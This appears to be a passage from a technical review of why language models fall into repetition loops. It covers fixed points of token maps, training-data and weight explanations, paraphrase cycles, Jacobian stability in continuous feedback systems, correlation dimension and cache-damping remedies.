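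*Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tests every token in the vocabularies of 19 models by feeding in two copies of the token and recording the model's top choice for the next one. If that choice is the same token again, the token is a fixed point of the two-token map. Among 3,471 strings that are single tokens in all twelve Pile-trained models, Pythia-410M has only eight fixed points. GPT-Neo-125M differs from it on whether a string is a fixed point in 276 cases, so GPT-Neo-125M must have at least 268.

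The model with more fixed points reached them less often. GPT-Neo has hundreds, but only about 5 of 96 random starts ended in one, compared with 44 for Pythia, which has a handful. Most of GPT-Neo's fixed points must have tiny basins, whereas almost half of all starts in Pythia end at the newline fixed point. Finding a fixed point is therefore weak evidence that text will reach it.

Tokens that don't repeat also help identify a model's family, since related models tend to map them to the same successor. By comparing these successors, Vera Zúñiga matched 10 of 12 models (83%) to the right family, compared with 14% expected by chance. But many successors barely outscore the next candidate, so rounding can change them. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed the successor for 2% of tokens in one model and 80% in another. Rounding Pythia-410M's weights to 4 bits removed all eight of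 its listed fixed points.

### Adding a prompt or widening the window

The census used no prompt. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, put the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents before the random pairs in six models. The fixed-point fraction rose from 0.21 to 0.98 in Falcon3-1B and from 0.33 to 1.00 in Minerva-3B. It fell almost to zero in the other four, including Pythia-410M, where the drop from 0.43 to 0.02 was as large as the gap between the Pythia and GPT-Neo families.

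Prefix length doesn't explain the effect. In one model the fraction was 0.948 without a prefix, 0.005 after a single beginning-of-text marker, 1.000 after nine tokens of prose, and zero after nine tokens of chat formatting. Vera Zúñiga proposed several general rules to predict from the prefix or the model whether the fraction would rise or fall, but abandoned each when more models or texts contradicted it. The effect also persisted when the starting pairs came from real text, so odd inputs don't explain it either.

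Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had much less effect. In one matched pair of models, it raised the score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, by 60.5 points and left the class unchanged. A single pair shows only that the class can stay the same after such training.

Widening the window removes most of the fixed points. When the map read 16 tokens instead of two, $\phi$ fell to zero in four of six models and to at most 0.10 in another. Vera Zúñiga concludes that the measurement describes how a model reads a fragment. The result does not show that loops fade as context grows, because $\phi$ excludes cycles longer than one token. The twelve-token harbour sentence would fit in a 16-token window, for example, but a trajectory that repeated it forever would add nothing to $\phi$.

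A model evidently doesn't need an attracting fixed point in the two-token map to loop in ordinary use. Vera Zúñiga introduced the map in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026), where 18 of 24 random starts in Pythia-410M ended at the newline. GPT-2 Medium had no such fixed point, and its trajectories reached 11 different endpoints. Yet GPT-2 Large, a bigger model in the same family, looped in nearly three quarters of the passages that Holtzman and colleagues generated with greedy decoding.

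The same paper warns that the results of such experiments can depend on their design. It arranged tokens in a ring and repeatedly redrew each one from its neighbours. As the temperature fell below about 0.44, the ring in Pythia-410M froze into newlines in a sharp change resembling a phase transition in physics. Vera Zúñiga measured the critical temperature to three decimal places before tracing the transition to the experiment's design. The transition depended on the very short window, and adding a single beginning-of-text marker cut the frozen share from 74% to 24%. The ring can also repair a changed token by redrawing it, whereas in ordinary generation the changed token stays in the text, as it did in all 96 trials on three Pythia models.

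### Training data or trained weights?

Researchers have attributed repetition to the text that models learn from and to mechanisms that training builds inside the network, such as attention heads that copy.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, argued for the data with an even smaller window. In their simplified model, the next word depends only on the current one. Let $B$ be the matrix of these probabilities, leaving out the end-of-text marker, and let $m$ be the average number of words that can follow a given word. Their measure of repetition is

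$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{m^k},$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up each word's probability of coming back after $2k$ steps, long enough to go around a loop of $k$ words twice. If a language has two words and each always leads to the other, then $m = 1$, every term equals 2, and the sum is infinite. If each word leads to itself or the other with equal probability, then $m = 2$ and the terms are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1. Greedy decoding turns any such language into the first kind, since it leaves every word with one successor.

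Fu and colleagues used an upper bound on $R$ to identify words with high "inflow" as the cause of repetition. A word's inflow is the probability that it follows each word, summed over all words. Text returns to such words often, and each return can start a loop. They concluded that repetition is "caused by the traits of our language itself". To extend the result to real models, they assumed that earlier context only adds small, independent random deviations to $B$ that average zero. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption in repetitive text, because each copy of a sentence pushes the probabilities in the same direction.

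Li, Lan and colleagues tested whether repetitive training data makes models repeat themselves in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023). For each of five datasets, they sorted the training texts by the share of two-word sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same text, split the sorted texts into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive greedy output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

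They also trained models on full datasets while randomly blocking attention to repeated phrases. On Wikipedia text, this reduced the share of repeated two-word sequences in the output from 47% to 10%, compared with under 4% in human text. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it only to 38%. Blocking repeated phrases also made the models worse at predicting real text. Repetition in the fine-tuning data affected the output too. Llama 2 scored 48% before fine-tuning, 15% after training on instruction data with little repetition, and 54% after training on instruction data built from Wikipedia text.

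High inflow explained repetition less well. Fu and colleagues had proposed merging frequent high-inflow word pairs into single words, which lowered the score from 47% to 42%. Li and colleagues merged only those pairs that also repeated within a sentence, about a quarter as much text, and got 44%. Merging the same number of high-inflow pairs chosen at random raised it to 52%. The benefit seems to come from removing repetition.

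The census gave a similar result. In 12 of 13 models, the most common endpoint ranked in the top tenth of words by inflow, but common words have high inflow anyway. When Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the endpoint had unusually high inflow in only one model. The median endpoint ranked at the 32nd percentile, below the 50th expected by chance. In separate tests on Spanish, Korean and Japanese text, only the Japanese endpoint had unusually high inflow.

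The contrast between model families in the census is evidence against a purely data-based account. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M were both trained on the Pile and are close in size, but their fixed-point fractions are 0.432 and 0.052. Vera Zúñiga had committed in advance to withdrawing the claim if the two fell into the same class. Both are transformers, so the broad type of architecture can't explain the difference. The tokenizer, the training schedule or the order of the data still could, and Vera Zúñiga doesn't identify which did. Pythia is also the only family trained on the Pile that the census found to be funnels.

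A comparison with deduplicated data is largely inconclusive. EleutherAI trained a second set of Pythia models on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, and the 410-million-parameter model remained a funnel, with a fraction of 0.427 instead of 0.458. But the deduplicated corpus held about 207 billion tokens and training used 300 billion, so the model was trained on much of it twice. This restored some of the repetition that deduplication had removed.

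Vera Zúñiga states that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment that changes their training, and that nobody has established how $\phi$ relates to repetition in generated text. The census shows that the corpus doesn't determine one narrow property of a model, which doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' main result. The two explanations are also more compatible than they seem, because blocking attention to repeated phrases doesn't change the training text but does change what the network learns to do with it. The experiment therefore supports a combined account, in which training on repetitive text produces a copying behavior that is stored in the network's weights.

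### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Repeated paraphrasing can also produce a state that can recur. A model paraphrases a text, and its answer becomes the next input in a fresh conversation. Only the text carries over, so it is the complete state.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models from four developers paraphrase text repeatedly for 15 rounds. Each round tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier. A sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate alternated between calling it "a safeguard" and "a protection". The researchers' score for this pattern was 1 minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart, as a fraction of their length. In English, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that hardly changed would also score high, but their comparison of all pairs of rounds shows the alternation,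 with even rounds resembling other even rounds and odd rounds resembling other odd ones.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter standard of exact repetition in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. Under greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Llama-3.1-8B wrote "The story commences with a prologue", then "The narrative begins with a prologue", and kept alternating between these two. The opening sentence isn't part of the cycle, so the trajectory entered it from outside, as it should if the cycle has a basin, though one example doesn't show how large the basin is.

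Sampling makes the cycles much looser. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds at temperature 0.7, and between 66% and 76% of the chains, depending on the dataset, still produced a new sentence during the last 50 rounds. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer. Wang and colleagues found stronger regularity at a similar temperature, but they also counted near-matches. In each round they generated ten candidates and kept the most probable, which is closer to greedy decoding.

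Wang and colleagues also tried to break the cycle by switching at random among four prompts or by alternating among four models. The two-step pattern persisted in both cases, and they concluded that the attractor reflects a statistical optimum common to many models. This seems at odds with the finding that the same prefix raises the fixed-point fraction in some models and lowers it in others. Vera Zúñiga points out that models in the paraphrasing chain follow an instruction at every step, while the two-token map involves no instruction, so the common cycle may come from the task. Paraphrasing is easy to reverse because the original is a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. Running the chains with other instructions, or on models without instruction tuning, would test this explanation.

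## Continuous feedback systems in which the attractor can be tested directly

Researchers analysed two systems in 2026 in which the model receives its own output as a vector. A vector can change by arbitrarily small amounts, unlike the tokens in the two-token map, so the feedback has a derivative, which shows whether small disturbances grow or die out.

### What the derivative reveals

Near a fixed point, each step of a map multiplies a small disturbance by the map's derivative there. The fixed point therefore attracts if the derivative is smaller than 1 in absolute value, and repels if it is larger. For the earlier rules $x \to 0.5x + 1$, $x \to 2x - 2$ and $x \to 4 - x$, the derivatives are 0.5, 2 and −1. For a cycle, the same test applies to the product of the derivatives at its points.

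Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, derives a one-dimensional map of this kind for models that read a weighted mixture of tokens instead of a single one. Suppose the mixture contains only tokens A and B, and let $u$ run from −1 (all B) through 0 (half each) to 1 (all A). Under simplifying assumptions, the next mixture is

$$u' = \tanh(Lu/2),$$

where $L$ measures how differently the model continues after A and after B. At $u = 0$ the derivative is $L/2$. If $L = 1$, the even mixture attracts, and a start at 0.5 gives 0.24, 0.12, 0.06. If $L = 4$, it repels, and a start at 0.1 gives 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94, approaching a new fixed point near 0.96. The derivative there is 0.17, so each step removes about five sixths of a small disturbance. The change at $L = 2$ is a bifurcation, a setting at which fixed points or cycles appear, vanish or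 change stability.

With many variables, the derivative becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, which lists how each output responds to each input. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it multiplies disturbances in certain directions. If all of them are below 1 in size, every small enough disturbance eventually dies out, although it may grow at first. The test doesn't show how large a disturbance can be and still die out.

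### Feeding back the average of the next words

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, applied this test to complete language models. The model, in most experiments Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, reads a fixed prompt of 37 tokens followed by one vector $x$ of 896 numbers. It computes a probability for every possible next token. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, and the average of all embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, replaces $x$ for the next step. This is the soft-token map,

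$$F(x) = E^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}(z(x)/T),$$

where $E$ holds the embeddings, $z(x)$ the scores and $T$ is the temperature. Near zero temperature it approaches greedy decoding with a one-token window, a close relative of the two-token map. Jones also varied a steering strength $\alpha$, which sets how much of a fixed vector the software adds to the hidden states halfway through the network.

The derivative has two factors:

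$$DF(x) = \frac{\Sigma_p}{T}\, J(x).$$

The Jacobian $J$ describes how the network's final hidden state responds to a change in $x$. The readout gain $\Sigma_p/T$ describes how the averaged embedding then responds to the change in the hidden state. $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the embeddings, which measures how widely they spread under the current probabilities. If only two tokens have appreciable probability, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when they are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has 99%. The readout therefore nearly eliminates disturbances when one token dominates, but can amplify them when several compete.

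Jones proved that at high enough temperatures the map shrinks all distances, so every start leads to the same fixed point. In the small Qwen model, this proof requires a temperature above 2,700, far beyond any practical setting. As the temperature nears zero, the map approaches greedy decoding, whose output must eventually cycle. In between, the model settles into cycles at some settings and becomes chaotic at others. When it is chaotic, its states never settle into a repeating sequence, and nearby states move apart exponentially on average. In the region that Jones mapped most closely, 30% of the settings met a short-run test for chaos, and 74% of a random sample of these were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. Temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in eleven of fourteen models.

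Some of the cycles are true attractors. At a temperature of about 0.70 and one steering strength, the model repeated "is it is it" forever from one start and wrote "The existence" paragraph after paragraph from another. At a nearby setting, Jones proved that both cycles exist and attract, using arithmetic that tracks every possible rounding error. The proof covers all 24 layers, but it guarantees basins with radii of only about $10^{-205}$ and $10^{-211}$. The actual basins must be much larger, because ordinary runs reach these cycles from starts that Jones didn't choose to be near them.

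One eight-step cycle shows why the test needs the whole cycle. Each step stretches disturbances in some direction, by a factor of 1.2 to 21, but over all eight steps disturbances shrink in every direction, and the largest eigenvalue is 0.011.

Jones tested more directly whether loops return after a small disturbance by running 384 of them twice, changing only how the processor grouped the calculations, which alters the last digits of the results through rounding. The two runs stayed within a relative distance of 0.01 for all 1,500 steps in 182 of 192 periodic loops, whereas they moved further apart in 190 of 192 chaotic ones. The text changed in 7 periodic loops and 173 chaotic ones. Deliberate pushes of $10^{-9}$ and larger separated the runs in more than 10% of the periodic loops, presumably by moving them into another basin.

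### When text and state disagree

Text can nearly repeat for a hundred tokens without an attractor, because it can stay close to a cycle that no longer exists. At a temperature of about 0.77, the "is it" cycle meets an unstable cycle when the steering strength rises to 0.0628, and both vanish. Just beyond that point, the map still changes the state very little near the old cycle. With the steering strength 0.00001 past the threshold, the model repeatedly stayed there for 40 to 70 rounds of two tokens before leaving. Jones predicted these passage times from the derivatives and was within one round in 42 of 48 tests.

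Conversely, tokens can repeat exactly even when the state never does. In one run, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token sequence for 2,000 steps while the state moved chaotically. The probability of the sequence's last token varied between 0.235 and 0.254, but that token always remained the most probable at its step. Jones found such repetition at 65 of the 182 chaotic settings along one line of temperatures.

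The route into chaos can also be invisible at first. The cycle "The existence" has three steps, because the blank line counts as a token. When one of its eigenvalues reaches −1, the cycle starts to alternate between two slightly different versions and takes six steps to repeat, but the top tokens stay the same. Further doublings follow at intervals that shrink each time by a factor approaching 4.669, Feigenbaum's constant, which also applies to period doubling in many one-variable maps.

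These systems differ from ordinary generation because the prompt never grows, each new vector overwrites the last, and the model's input is a blend that no single token could represent. Jones found that "is it" was not a cycle under greedy decoding with the same one-token window at any steering strength tested. The cycle exists in the continuous system because the blend contains some "there" along with "it", and some "'s" along with "is".

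Vera Zúñiga proposes checking such experiments by keeping the model fixed, changing how the feedback is set up and seeing which results change. In Jones's experiments, the share of tested temperatures that produced chaos rose from one third to more than four fifths when Qwen2.5-7B read its last 8 or 16 soft tokens instead of one. The amount of chaos therefore depends partly on the feedback arrangement, and a longer memory doesn't necessarily make the system settle.

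### A diffusion model that rereads its own draft

Diffusion language models generate a whole passage at once, starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. *ELF* (2026) describes one that keeps the passage as continuous vectors and chooses tokens only at the end. The model uses self-conditioning, so at each step the network also receives its previous prediction of the finished passage. Each step produces a new draft of the passage instead of a new token, so a fixed point is a draft that has stopped changing.

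These drafts tend to become repetitive, though the repetition is much milder than an endless loop. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes logo-design instructions that contain "button on the top" eight times. In passages by the ELF-B model, 7.28% of four-word sequences had appeared earlier in the same passage. Ninety percent of the passages were more repetitive than 95% of BBC news articles.

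Multiplying the fed-back guess by a factor between 0 and 1 tested whether self-conditioning causes the repetition. The repetition rate was 0.09% with the feedback off, 1.55% at a factor of 0.4 and 7.22% at full strength. Switching the feedback off also lowered the grammar score from 79.8 to 52.0, so repetition may have fallen only because the model malfunctions without an input it has learned to use. But a separate model trained without self-conditioning also produced almost no repetition, so the feedback is a cause, at least in this family of models.

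Whether it works through an attractor is less certain. Zhang and colleagues paused the process 85% of the way through, held the noisy passage fixed, averaged the model's guess over all positions and fed this average back 200 times. The relative change per round fell from 0.116 to about 0.00009, as expected near an attracting fixed point. Their estimate of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue also stayed below one at each stage they measured.

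The ratio between the largest and second-largest gains grew from 1.00 at 40% of the way to 3.04 at 80%, while repetition in the drafts rose from 3.2% to 11.6%. A large ratio makes one direction dominant. With gains of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, five rounds would leave 59% of a disturbance along the first direction and only 0.2% along the second. Zhang and colleagues call the attractor "effectively one-dimensional", but add that their measurements don't establish that the system is exactly one-dimensional.

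Their remedy, Attractor-Contrast-Escape, subtracts a direction associated with repetition from the feedback. They generated 4,096 passages, averaged the feedback in the most repetitive quarter and in the least repetitive quarter, and took the difference between the two averages. Subtracting a fixed amount of this direction at every step had the following effects on new passages:

| Measure | Normal feedback | With subtraction |
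|---|---|---|
| Repeated four-word sequences | 7.28% | 4.48% |
| Passages above the news threshold | 90.00% | 74.02% |
| Grammar score | 80.21 | 80.57 |
| Similarity to human text (MAUVE, out of 100) | 23.63 | 19.74 |

In a separate comparison, subtracting a random direction raised repetition from 7.22% to 8.62%, so the choice of direction matters. Using four times the usual strength reduced repetition to 1.85%, but the similarity score fell sharply to 4.89.

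That the subtraction works doesn't confirm the attractor account. The subtracted direction only partly matches the dominant direction of the Jacobian, with a cosine similarity between 0.45 and 0.56, compared with about 0.04 for a random direction. Subtracting the Jacobian's dominant direction instead reduced repetition less consistently. Like the penalties on repeated tokens, the subtraction also stays on throughout, so it can't be used to test whether the model returns to the loop once the intervention ends.

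Convergence may be a normal part of self-conditioning. In *Self-Conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-Point Flows*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that an ideally trained model would give the same best guess regardless of the earlier guess it received, which would make every gain zero. They found that the feedback converges toward a fixed point in ELF and a similar model, LangFlow, and regard this as an improvement. With more rounds of feedback, the text became more predictable to GPT-2 Large, which is a common measure of quality, while the variety of single words stayed close to that of human text. Zhang and colleagues object that repetition improves this predictability score, and a count of single words can miss recycled phrases. But if the feedback converges for good drafts as well as bad ones, convergence can't explain why some fixed points are repetitive.

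*Improving Few-Step Language Flows with Untied Self-Conditioning* (2026) gives another reason why the feedback can do harm. During generation, the noisy passage and the fed-back guess influence each other in a way they don't during training. When this influence is strong, an amount of feedback that otherwise helps becomes harmful. The attractor account does fit the rise in ELF-B's repetition rate from 2.17% with 32 denoising steps to 15.29% with 128, as one would expect if longer runs moved closer to a repetitive state.

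### What carries over to ordinary models

An ordinary model passes a single chosen token to the next step, not an average of the candidates. Under greedy decoding, a small change in the scores usually leaves that token the same but occasionally changes it. The derivative of the choice is zero except at exact ties, where it doesn't exist, so the Jacobian test gives no useful information about the tokens.

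Another problem is that the context grows, and each new token changes the map. Backour shows that analysis is sometimes still possible. If $L$ changes at every step but always stays above some value greater than 2, and nothing else favours either token, the initial majority persists and the mixture ends up at least as lopsided as the fixed point for that value. If $L$ always stays below some value less than 2, different mixtures become indistinguishable. In tests on Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B where the context changed over 50 steps, $L$ was mostly above 2. However, these results concern which of two continuations comes to dominate, and the dominant continuation need not be repetitive.

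The readout gain is more directly relevant, because in an ordinary model too, the effect of a small change in a token's score on its probability is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Raising the score by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0001 to one of 0.999. As self-reinforcement raises the probabilities of the loop's tokens toward 1, small disturbances in the last hidden state have less and less effect on the output. In Jones's map this would make them die out, because the fed-back vector is the only link between steps. A transformer's cache also carries changes in keys and values forward, without passing through the readout.

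A closer equivalent of the Jacobian test would keep the looping tokens fixed, slightly alter the keys and values of one copy of the sentence, and measure whether the differences shrink in later copies. If they did, the hidden states would be returning in the weaker sense that a growing cache allows, though changing a word might still break the loop.

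## An essay that collapses into a loop: the shrinking dimension of the trajectory

The Jacobian test doesn't work for text that an ordinary model writes. Du and Tanaka-Ishii instead measured how much room the model's states still have to move in as the text goes on. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction training, and had it continue an encyclopedia article on Heidegger from the first 1,000 tokens. In one example, at temperature 0.5, the model wrote about 50 tokens of sensible prose, then a sentence defining "the aestheticization of art", which it repeated over and over.

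They attribute such loops to "geometric collapse", in which the trajectory shrinks into a region with few independent directions. Testing this requires a way to count those directions.

### Counting close pairs

For a trajectory of states $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the correlation sum is the share of all pairs of states that lie closer together than some distance $\varepsilon$:

$$C_t(\varepsilon) = \frac{2}{t(t-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert < \varepsilon\big),$$

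where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the states spread evenly along a line, halving $\varepsilon$ halves the number of close pairs. If they spread over a surface, it leaves a quarter of them. In general, $C$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^d$ at small distances, and the exponent $d$ is the correlation dimension. On a graph of $\log C$ against $\log \varepsilon$, it is the slope. It need not be a whole number. At a dimension of 6.5, halving the distance leaves about one close pair in 90.

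Suppose a trajectory of 400 points cycles exactly through four states, visiting each 100 times. The trajectory has $400 \times 399/2 = 79{,}800$ pairs of points. The 100 visits to each state form $100 \times 99/2 = 4{,}950$ pairs of identical points, which makes 19,800 for all four states. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the smallest gap between the states, only these identical pairs count, and the correlation sum is $19{,}800/79{,}800$, or about 0.25. It doesn't change as $\varepsilon$ shrinks further, so the slope is zero.

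Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, use the vector of log-probabilities for the next token as the state of a language model. If the vectors at two positions nearly match, the model predicts much the same continuation at both, and a writer could in theory leave out the text between them. Du and Tanaka-Ishii interpret such a pair as a possible skip. Skips in ordinary prose range from single words to whole sentences.

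### How ordinary and degenerate text score

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024) made the first measurements in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*. They fed *Don Quixote* to GPT2-xl and obtained a correlation dimension of 6.42. Across 144 books in four languages, the language averages ranged from 5.84 for German to 7.30 for Japanese. Shuffling the words of English books raised the dimension to about 13, and randomizing the model's weights raised it to about 80.

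The researchers calculated these values using only positions where the model gave every token a probability below 0.5. When they included the other positions, the slope fell below 2 at small distances, even though the text was a novel. Most positions in a loop also have one token with a probability of 0.5 or more, so some of the low dimension of looping text could reflect the model's confidence rather than cycles.

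The 2025 study dropped the filter and measured straight-line distance between log-probability vectors. Taking logarithms gives unlikely tokens more influence. Two vectors can lie far apart even if both make a full stop almost certain, because they may rank the thousands of unlikely tokens differently. For 60 long articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average dimension was again near 6.5 for well-trained models. For computer programs, it was about 5.

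To test whether the measure detects degenerate text, Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o answer twenty general prompts normally, blandly and incoherently. They made repetitive versions by repeating the first sentence of a normal answer until the passage was about as long as the original. Another model, Falcon3-10B, scored the texts. The table also lists perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text.

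| Text | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

All three kinds of degenerate text had a lower dimension than normal text, whereas perplexity fell for two and rose for the third. But a low dimension isn't enough to identify a loop, because incoherent text scored about as low as repetitive text, and some good writing scores low too. With the same Falcon model, the encyclopedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma had a dimension of 4.10. The score also depends on the model used. An article containing a long list of obscure theologians measured 8.49 with Falcon3-10B, which could recall many of the names, and 3.56 with Qwen2.5-7B, which generated made-up ones.

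Twelve short patterns repeated exactly, such as "ab" or "012", also had dimensions well above zero, between 1.58 and 2.29. Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare this to a random walk, whose path has a dimension of 2. So the log-probability vectors weren't periodic, even though the text was. The researchers excluded the smallest distances, where rounding errors dominate. Since late repetitions probably differ by very little, the measured slope may mostly describe how the vectors move during the early ones. The vectors may still converge eventually. Duan and colleagues found near-identical activations in late repetitions, which suggests that they do.

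The dimension also changes during pretraining, even while perplexity steadily improves. It first drops quickly as the model learns which word tends to follow which. It then rises as the model starts to use longer context, and finally declines slowly, which Du and Tanaka-Ishii interpret as the model learning to treat different contexts alike. In two small Pythia models, with 14 and 160 million parameters, the dimension instead rose to about 8 near the end of training, as the models became worse at repeating a sequence of symbols from the prompt. Copying from the context, a common explanation for loops, thus seems to go with a lower dimension in normal text as well.

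### Collapse at constant entropy

In 2026, Du and Tanaka-Ishii updated the dimension after every token in a run at temperature 1.0. They compared it with two simpler signals, the entropy of the next-token probabilities and Distinct-2. Distinct-2 is the number of different adjacent word pairs in the text divided by the total number of pairs. For example, ten copies of the twelve-token harbour sentence contain 119 pairs but only 12 different ones, so they score 0.10. In the run, entropy fluctuated long before any loop, and Distinct-2 dropped only once the repetition was obvious. The dimension stayed stable during normal text and fell sharply as the trajectory collapsed.

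Self-reinforcement makes the tokens of a loop more and more certain, so a more informative experiment tested whether a loop is simply a state in which entropy has fallen to zero. The researchers adjusted the temperature at every step to hold entropy at a target. An entropy of 2 nats corresponds to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens, and 1 nat to fewer than three. The text still collapsed when the target was low. At 2 nats, exact loops were less common, but the dimension still fell, and the model reused templates or kept returning to the same idea.

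Constant entropy also rules out the locks that Chen and Wang describe. The sampler kept the 50 most likely tokens and then applied top-p at 0.9. If 50 candidates have an entropy of 1 nat, the most likely one can have a probability of at most about 0.85, so top-p always left at least two tokens to choose from. The text kept returning to its template despite these continual random choices, which is some evidence of attraction. However, the choices were among words that were already plausible under the model, and a small change of wording may not disturb the text much.

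In the runs at fixed temperature, the top-p setting could still have locked some loops.

### A toy model of the trap

Du and Tanaka-Ishii use a small model to show how a trajectory can lose room. A point moves in a plane. At every step, the model draws one of several rules at random. Each rule multiplies the point's distance from the origin by 0.6, rotates the point by 60 degrees, and shifts it two units left or right. The probability of a shift to the right is

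$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2m/\beta}},$$

where $m$ is the average of all earlier horizontal positions and $\beta$ acts as a temperature. If the point has spent more time on the right, it becomes more likely to move right again. With $m = 1$, the probability is 73% at $\beta = 2$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.5$. In their simulations, the point roamed over both halves of the plane at the higher temperature and stayed in one half at the lower one. Shrinking $m$ by one part in 10,000 at each step was enough to free it.

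They write that this model "is not intended as a faithful derivation" of how a transformer's cache evolves, and that language models don't strictly meet its conditions. The most important condition is that every rule pulls points closer together. This guarantees attraction in the model, whereas in a language model attraction has to be shown. The trapped point also keeps moving irregularly within its half of the plane instead of looping, so the model illustrates confinement, which is more like a text stuck on one topic than one stuck on a single sentence.

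The comparison is useful mainly because of $m$, which carries the whole history forward, as a transformer's cache does, and changes much more slowly than the point itself. Du and Tanaka-Ishii therefore looked for slowly changing quantities in the cache.

### Finding and damping the slowest direction

Let $v_t$ be the row of values that token $t$ adds to the cache in one attention head, after subtracting the average row. Choose a direction $u$ and follow the single number $s_t = u^\top v_t$, which is the row's position along it. If $s_t$ changes slowly, each value resembles the one before. The correlation between neighbouring values measures this:

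$$\lambda(u) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_{t+1}s_t]}{\mathbb{E}[s_t^2]} = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_\Delta u}{u^\top \Sigma u}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the rows, and $\Sigma_\Delta$ is the covariance between each row and the next, averaged with its transpose to make it symmetric. To find the most persistent direction, set the derivative of $\lambda(u)$ with respect to $u$ to zero. This gives

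$$\Sigma_\Delta u = \lambda\, \Sigma u,$$

which mathematicians call a generalized eigenvalue problem. Its solutions are directions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ equal to its correlation from one token to the next. If the statistics of the rows don't change over time, every eigenvalue lies between −1 and 1.

In a run that collapsed, the largest eigenvalue was already close to 1 in most layers before the onset. Around the onset, it rose further in some layers while the second largest quickly fell toward 0, leaving a single direction dominant. The fall of the second eigenvalue is a better sign of collapse, because the largest is also close to 1 in normal text. In a run without collapse, the eigenvalues other than the largest mostly stayed between 0.5 and 0.8.

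An exact loop would produce a different pattern. If the rows repeat every $L$ tokens and otherwise differ freely, the slowest motion is a wave that takes $L$ tokens to complete, and its correlation from one token to the next is $\cos(360°/L)$. Such a wave needs two directions, just as circular motion does, so the two largest eigenvalues should be equal. Both would be 0.87 for the twelve-token harbour sentence and 0 for a cycle of four states. One eigenvalue near 1 and another near 0 suggest a slow drift in one direction. The published values are averages over attention heads and come from an approximate calculation, so they can't exclude a cycle in some heads. But they support a persistent bias, like $m$ in the toy model, better than a limit cycle.

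The remedy, Reinforced Mode Regulation, weakens the persistent directions. It selects those with eigenvalues above 0.8, collects them as the columns of a matrix $U$, and changes the stored values $V$ to

$$V - \eta\, \Gamma\, V U U^\top.$$

The product $VUU^\top$ is the part of each row of $V$ that lies along the selected directions. With $\eta = 0.7$, the newest row loses about 70% of that part. The diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ weakens the effect for older rows, so a row from 100 tokens earlier loses about 42% and one from 500 tokens earlier about 6%. The rest of each row stays the same. The keys also stay the same, because changing them would alter which tokens the model attends to. Applying the step once every ten tokens was enough.

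### How well damping works

The researchers counted a continuation of 1,000 tokens as uncollapsed if its dimension remained above 8. At temperature 0.7, damping raised the share of uncollapsed texts from 8% to 56%. With entropy held at 1 nat, it raised the share from 5% to 33%. As a control, they damped the same number of randomly chosen directions equally strongly. This worked less well, so the benefit depends on which directions in the cache the method damps.

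This is the best causal evidence that something persistent in the cache helps sustain the collapse. But like the penalties on repeated tokens, the damping stays on throughout, so it doesn't test for attraction. Many failures also remain unexplained, since 44% of the texts at temperature 0.7 collapsed despite the damping.

Another problem is that the same measure defines both the collapse and the recovery. Damping changes the model's internal values, which could spread out the log-probability vectors without improving the text. The random control makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. Du and Tanaka-Ishii acknowledge that the cut-off isn't a complete definition of quality. As independent evidence, they point out that exact loops became more common under standard decoding at the same low temperatures and entropies at which the dimension fell. That validates the measure for text generated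 without damping. Counting exact loops and reused templates at temperature 0.7, with and without damping, would be a stronger check.

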